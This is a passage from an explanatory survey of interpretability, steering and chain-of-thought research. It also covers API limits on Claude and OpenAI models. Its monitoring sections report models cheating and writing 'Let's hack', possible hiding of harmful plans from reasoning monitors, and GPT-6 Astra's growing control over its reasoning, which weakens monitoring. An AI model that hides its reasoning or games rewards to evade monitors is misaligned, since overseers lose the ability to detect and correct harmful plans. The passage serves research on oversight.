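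Text written after the answer has settled may still be useful. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found that three 32-billion-parameter models stated an answer 6 to 10 times on average, but proposed only one distinct answer in 84 to 89 percent of runs. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so most checks will look superfluous afterwards. In the other 11 to 16 percent of runs, however, the models considered another answer.

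### Steering by adding a vector

Researchers can also change a model's behavior by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations while it writes. A common way to find the vector is to average the activations at places where the model shows some behavior and subtract the average from places where it does not:

```
v  = average activations with the behavior − average activations without it
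h′ = h + α × v
```

Here h is the original activation at one layer, h′ is the new one, and α sets the strength. A negative α should suppress the behavior. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues used this method to make three small DeepSeek-R1 models backtrack or express uncertainty more or less often. Training for reasoning may build on directions the model already has. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a vector taken from a model before such training made the trained version backtrack.

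Cheng and colleagues found that a vector for confidence also controls backtracking. After each answer a model proposed, they appended the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the number the model predicted. To get the vector, they subtracted the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence. Adding the vector after a proposed answer shortened the rest of the reasoning by about 1,300 tokens on average, and subtracting it lengthened the reasoning by about 2,500. Neither change affected accuracy much. A vector based on backtracking hardly changed the models' stated confidence.

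An average like this can mix several behaviors. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to try to separate them. This second network learns to rebuild the main network's activations from a small number of features, chosen from many thousands. Each feature has its own vector, which researchers can add to the activations separately.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, found a feature that starts step-by-step reasoning. They compared activations with and without a request to reason, then tested the features that differed most. In the main experiment, the prompt asked for a direct answer, and they increased one feature's activation only while the model produced its first token. The table shows the results on school mathematics.

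| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, feature added | Prompted chain of thought | Average tokens in the three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 17 / 83 / 234 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 12 / 53 / 268 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 14 / 357 / 400 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 32 / 141 / 421 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 6 / 243 / 193 |
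| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 5 / 101 / 181 |

The longer replies show that the feature makes the models write out steps, much as a prompt does, so the gains are not evidence that the models solved the problems silently. The feature also responds to more than the usual phrases of step-by-step reasoning. It was less active when He and colleagues asked a model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore", without calculating anything, than when they asked a direct question.

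In a reverse test, suppressing 25 related features while Qwen3-4B wrote a prompted chain of thought cut its accuracy on school mathematics from 61.1 to 12.1 percent. Its replies stayed about the same length, so length alone did not produce the right answers.

Adding the feature gave little or no benefit on graduate-level science questions. He et al. suggest that these questions depend less on multi-step reasoning, but a limit on response length may be the real cause. With a prompted chain of thought, responses from three of the six models averaged 495 to 510 tokens with little variation, as if a limit had cut them off. Five of the six models scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

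Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, controlled how a model reasons once it has started. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that trigger five strategies: rereading the problem, planning, backtracking, checking by another method and exploring an assumption. They first eliminated more than 99 percent of the features by keeping only those that raise the probability of words typical of a strategy, such as "another" for checking by another method. They then tested the remaining features on sample problems and kept the best one for each strategy.

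The researchers steered R1-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B for 512 tokens. Three language models then voted on whether the steered text showed the strategy more clearly than unsteered text did. The table gives the average success rate for both models and all five strategies.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the probability of typical words | 41% | 49% |
| Insert an instruction into the reasoning | 43% | 51% |
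| Add a vector based on averages | 62% | 72% |
| Add a single feature | 76% | 87% |

The difference was largest for strategies that interrupt the current line of thought. On competition mathematics, an inserted instruction produced backtracking in 21 percent of cases in one model and 12 percent in the other. Steering with the feature produced it in 69 and 78 percent. The typical words alone did not have this effect. When the researchers only made the word "another" more likely, one model wrote it but kept testing values in the same way.

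Changing the strategy corrected relatively few mistakes. Fang and colleagues took wrong solutions, added "wait" and steered the continuation with a strategy that a separate program had chosen for the problem. This corrected 33 percent of R1-Llama-8B's errors on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 21 percent for "wait" alone, and 6 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 1 percent. Across the two models and three benchmarks, the average gain over "wait" alone was 7 percentage points. Earlier experiments with "Wait" showed that forced rechecking can also spoil right answers. Fang and colleagues tested only wrong solutions, so they could not measure that loss, although they describe their result as a gain in accuracy.

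### A signal that can be read but not used for steering

The vectors described so far control behaviors that may or may not help. A vector that represented correct reasoning would be more useful. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues searched for one in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (October 2026), using a number game they call ChainSearch. The player combines some of six numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50, 75 and a target of 425, starting with 6 × 75 = 450 is a mistake, because the remaining numbers can no longer make 425. The model has to write BACK, return to the earlier position, and find 10 × 50 = 500 and then 500 − 75 = 425.

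The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on solutions with such dead ends. The model was small enough for them to test every part of it at many points in the solution. A program could also check exactly whether each position still allowed a solution.

Probes could predict whether the final answer would be right, and their score rose to about 0.94 as the solution progressed. This score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful solution above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

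Yet steering with these signals did not reliably help. The researchers tried vectors taken from the probes, vectors taken from averages, and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. In tests on 256 problems, one of the best attempts at steering attention heads, the units that draw on earlier tokens, improved 5 answers and worsened 3. A probe vector applied to all 22 heads improved 3 and worsened 7. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

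Being able to predict success from the activations therefore doesn't mean being able to cause it. One possible reason is that the right next move differs from puzzle to puzzle, while the vector is always the same. It might make the model backtrack more, but it can't supply the specific step a puzzle needs, such as 10 × 50. Nwadike and colleagues suggest instead that a linear direction may be too simple to capture what matters for correct reasoning. The result comes from one tiny model and one game, and a larger model might behave differently.

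### Reading the reasoning to oversee a model

Companies and researchers also read chains of thought to check whether a model is about to do something harmful. A monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious parts. A controller can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or send it to a person.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. First, a transformer has limited depth, so some of the reasoning behind a complicated plan must appear in the text. Second, models often write down their reasoning even on easier tasks. In earlier tests, models that cheated or followed malicious instructions on a website often wrote that they were doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor that reads these phrases can catch misbehavior before the model acts, including misbehavior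 that the actions alone would not reveal.

Korbak and colleagues accept that a model's written chain of thought is incomplete. A model might write down harmless parts of its reasoning and carry out the harmful part in its activations, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. They therefore recommend monitoring the chain of thought as an additional layer of safety and warn against treating a harmless-looking one as strong evidence that a model is safe.

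The experiments on settled answers support both sides of this argument. DeepSeek-R1's text tracked its progress closely on hard science questions, where it probably needed the written steps. On easier questions, a monitor may be reading text that had little to do with the decision. Li and colleagues argue that the written reasoning is an unreliable record of when a model reached its answer. They also found that models tended to benefit more from a chain of thought on tasks where the text and the internal signal agreed less, though this pattern depended heavily on one planning benchmark. But a monitor can find a harmful plan in the text without knowing exactly when the model settled on it.

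A monitor's success is thus separate from faithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give an example of each without the other. In a task about security flaws in code, they found signals inside the network that influenced the output, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common result, even when given the reference answer. In a task where a hint from an authority could sway the model, a monitor correctly identified the changed answers, but the researchers could not isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes using seven kinds of internal analysis.

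*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead scores the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed for the answer). The paper concludes that models at the time were typically monitorable on tasks where they needed a chain of thought. Its scores measure ordinary behavior and do not account for a model that deliberately hides its reasoning.

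Future training could make monitoring less useful. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions, and that rewarding only the final answer may let the reasoning text drift away from readable language. New models that reason in internal vectors might not need text at all. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another risk, rewards that do not match what the developer wanted. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) instead makes monitorability an explicit goal of training. The 2025 paper on legibility and coverage advises against training on its own scores, because a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

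Boppana and colleagues propose monitoring activations as well as text, to cover cases where the text does not reveal the model's conclusion. A probe can work without the model writing anything down, but researchers have to decide in advance what to train it to detect, whereas someone reading the text can notice a plan that nobody thought to look for.

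## What commercial systems let outside programs see and change

To edit a model's reasoning or read its activations, researchers need control over the software that runs the model. Developers who use a commercial model don't have that control. Their programs can only send what the provider's API, an online interface, accepts and read what it returns. Over several releases, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has withdrawn some controls that outside programs once had.

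### Reading the reasoning and setting its length

OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of the models it hosts. Developers can request a summary, and can also get the reasoning in encrypted form to send back in later turns. Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", and the sample request in Anthropic's *Extended thinking* also returns a summary. An outside verifier can therefore check only the summary and cannot tell what it leaves out.

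Older Claude models accepted a thinking budget of at least 1,024 tokens, which served as a target rather than a strict limit. From Claude 4.7 on, the API rejects such budgets, and developers choose an effort level instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same five for one of Anthropic's models. The level influences how much the model thinks, but the model still determines when its thinking ends.

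A developer can also limit the total length of the output. Thinking counts toward this limit, so a request with a low limit can end before Claude has written any of its reply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. In budget forcing, by contrast, the controller closes the reasoning and makes the model answer. Prompts have become less effective at preventing thinking. Fable 5.1 usually followed a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests, such a line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

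### Starting the reply with supplied text

Anthropic once recommended prefilling, a more direct form of control in which the developer writes the first words of Claude's reply and Claude continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* suggested starting with an opening brace so that Claude would skip an introduction and write JSON. In another example, the developer asked for Claude's favorite color and supplied a reply ending in "it would be green because", so Claude had to justify a choice the developer had made. Somov and colleagues used prefilling to insert their edited checklists.

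Anthropic removed prefilling in Claude Opus 4.6, a change that Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more* listed as breaking existing code. A request with a prefilled reply now returns an error. Anthropic recommends using the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or structured outputs, which enforce a format. These can replace a prefilled opening brace, but they can't make Claude continue from a sentence or checklist that someone else wrote.

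A researcher can still write a complete earlier reply and present it as Claude's, because the developer's program supplies the conversation history. The researcher could put the edited checklist in that reply and ask for the grade in the next message. But Claude would begin a new reply, possibly with new thinking, so this test would differ from the one Somov and colleagues ran.

### Locking the reasoning to its conversation

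In a multi-turn conversation, the developer's program sends the whole history with each request, including Claude's encrypted thinking blocks. The program cannot rewrite the reasoning in a block, but it used to be able to change the messages before the block and send everything back. Claude would then read its old reasoning in a new context.

On newer models, Anthropic checks for such changes. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* explains that the checks are meant to make illicit distillation harder. Distillation means training one model on another's output. A user could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to print the reasoning that the encryption was meant to hide. Anthropic says that some groups distill Claude on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that the models they train can gain Claude's capabilities without its safeguards against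 misuse.

A technical guide with the same title, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, describes three things that a block can be tied to:

- The earlier conversation, including the system prompt, the list of tools and every previous message. If any of these has changed, the request can fail.
- The model. Fable 5.2 can read Fable 5.1's blocks, for example, but Fable 5.1 cannot read Fable 5.2's. The API leaves out blocks that a model cannot read.
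- The account, on some models. The API also leaves out blocks from an unrelated account.

Suppose a program gives Claude a word problem about a cafeteria with 23 apples, and Claude thinks and answers 9. The program then changes 23 to 25 in the first message and sends the conversation back with a follow-up question. Fable 5.2 returns an error. The developer can instead have the API drop the first mismatched thinking block and every thinking block after it, in which case Claude answers the follow-up without that earlier reasoning.

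This rules out some experiments as well as distillation. Li, Shi and Li swapped a document after the model had reasoned from it. Their test would not work on Fable 5.2, because the swap would either cause an error or remove the reasoning being studied.

The check also affects ordinary controllers that shorten old messages, insert reminders or change the available tools during a conversation. In general, controllers now have to add to a conversation instead of rewriting it. Anthropic offers a service that summarises older turns and a way to add or remove tools without editing the history, and a program can append a new system message. If a developer has to remove a password or other secret from the history, Anthropic advises also removing all thinking that comes after it.

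### Forced tool calls

Developers could also make Claude Fable 5 call a tool, either a particular one or any from a list. Fable 5.1 returns an error for both settings, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Developers can still forbid tool calls or let Claude choose whether to make them.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, explains that a forced tool call made the model skip its thinking and put its reasoning in the tool's inputs instead. LiteLLM, which makes software for the same purpose, also says a forced call would skip the thinking. Both accounts are consistent with the large loss of accuracy Fan measured when GPT-4o-mini had to reply with a function call.

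Anthropic suggests naming the tool in the prompt and turning on a strict setting that makes any call match the required form. If the application needs a call at a certain point, the developer can append a system message telling Claude to begin its response with that call. Developers who forced a call just to get JSON can use structured outputs instead. None of these methods guarantees that Claude will call the tool, so the controller has to check whether it did.

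The table shows how three successive models handle these requests.

| Request | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the reply with supplied text | Error | Error | Error |
| Force a tool call | Accepted | Error | Error |
| Edit earlier turns and send back the thinking that followed | Accepted | Error for accounts created since August 31, 2026 | Error for all accounts |

The remaining format controls constrain the reply or the tool call but not the thinking. A similar arrangement protected accuracy in the format experiments, where models reasoned first and filled in the form afterwards. But it weakens the case for schema-guided reasoning, because Claude may settle on a grade while thinking and then use the rubric only to record or justify it.

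### Asking the model to control its own reasoning

A developer who cannot edit the reasoning can still ask the model to reason in a certain form. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six open-weight reasoning models follow such requests. Each of 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions was paired with one of six instructions: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a fixed disclaimer, write JSON, write only capital letters, or avoid commas. The instruction applied to the reasoning in one condition and to the reply in the other.

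On average, the models followed the instruction in 57.3 percent of replies but only 15.6 percent of reasoning traces. No model ever reasoned in JSON or entirely in capitals. Every model reasoned in the requested language more than 27 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 always did. When asked to reason in fewer than five words about 10 + 5, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the limit in its first sentence: "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words."

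Even the 15.6 percent average includes some accidental successes, because Kwon and colleagues set each word limit so that about a fifth of the model's ordinary reasoning would already meet it. When they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of compliant reasoning, its overall score rose from 11 to 27 percent, but it still failed to follow most instructions.

They left out closed models because the APIs did not provide the reasoning traces in October 2025. OpenAI can read its own models' reasoning, and in March 2026 it published results from a larger test, CoT-Control, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Each of the test's more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning. A model might have to avoid certain relevant words, use only lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence.

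The 13 models followed these instructions between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. They often wrote that they were failing to comply but kept failing, so misunderstanding does not explain the low rates. Larger models complied somewhat more often, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning lowered compliance. One small open-weight model's compliance rate fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance slightly.

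Kwon and colleagues want models to follow such instructions because a program could then check the reasoning more easily. OpenAI considers low compliance good news, because a model that cannot reshape its reasoning on request may also be unable to hide a harmful plan from a monitor. These positions conflict only if developers need to control the hidden reasoning itself. Developers cannot confirm that a hosted OpenAI model's raw reasoning is in JSON, but they can have the model put the rubric or query in its visible reply and check it there.

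### A rapid rise in control

OpenAI now reports this measure in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's safety tests. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the instructions only 0.3 percent of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, reports a much higher rate for GPT-6 Astra, which followed 60.9 percent of the instructions in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

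OpenAI compared reasoning of similar lengths because longer reasoning is harder to control. The 0.3 percent for GPT-5.4 comes from longer text, so it isn't comparable with the other figures. Matching by length may also select different questions for each model, because models differ in how much they write. But the increase appeared on all three question sets and for all eight kinds of instruction, so differences in the questions are unlikely to explain most of it.

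In one example, the model had to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 Thinking discussed the instruction and then broke it. GPT-6 Astra wrote out the whole calculation in alternating letters and chose the correct answer. In another example, the model had to identify the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. GPT-6 Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

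The second example shows that the model could answer without writing any relevant steps. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do many more tasks than its predecessors when prevented from reasoning in text. The rise in control correlated with this ability. OpenAI has not established the cause, but it is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning during training. Control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models.

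Monitoring also became harder. GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often left out evidence that a monitor needed, and telling the model about a monitor could make it write less. However, OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. Korbak and colleagues' argument for monitoring difficult tasks therefore still holds for this model, but it covers fewer tasks than before.

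### Open-weight models as substitutes

Because of these restrictions, most experiments that edit reasoning use open-weight models. OpenAI's hosted models do not provide their full reasoning, but its open-weight models do, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can work with it. One experiment inserted a sentence into the reasoning of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but such tests are rare.

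The open-weight results may not apply to the strongest closed models. GPT-6 Astra can do more without written steps, so an edit that changes a weaker model's answer might have no effect on it, much as Qwen3-235B rarely followed edited code traces. But a stronger model may still depend on its written steps for harder problems. The fairest comparison would use problems that each model can solve only with a chain of thought, but outside researchers cannot set this up for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI does not plan to offer a setting without reasoning.

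Even models from the same developer can behave differently. GPT-5.5 Thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all come from OpenAI, but the share of instructions about their reasoning that they followed ranged from almost none to more than half, so an experiment on gpt-oss is weak evidence about any of them. Li and Goyal found that open-weight models also differ greatly in how well they recover from misplaced reasoning.

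Some outside testers get more access than ordinary developers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. It had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 on how often each model mentioned being tested. Testers who can read a model's reasoning but not change it cannot find out whether changing a step would change the answer.
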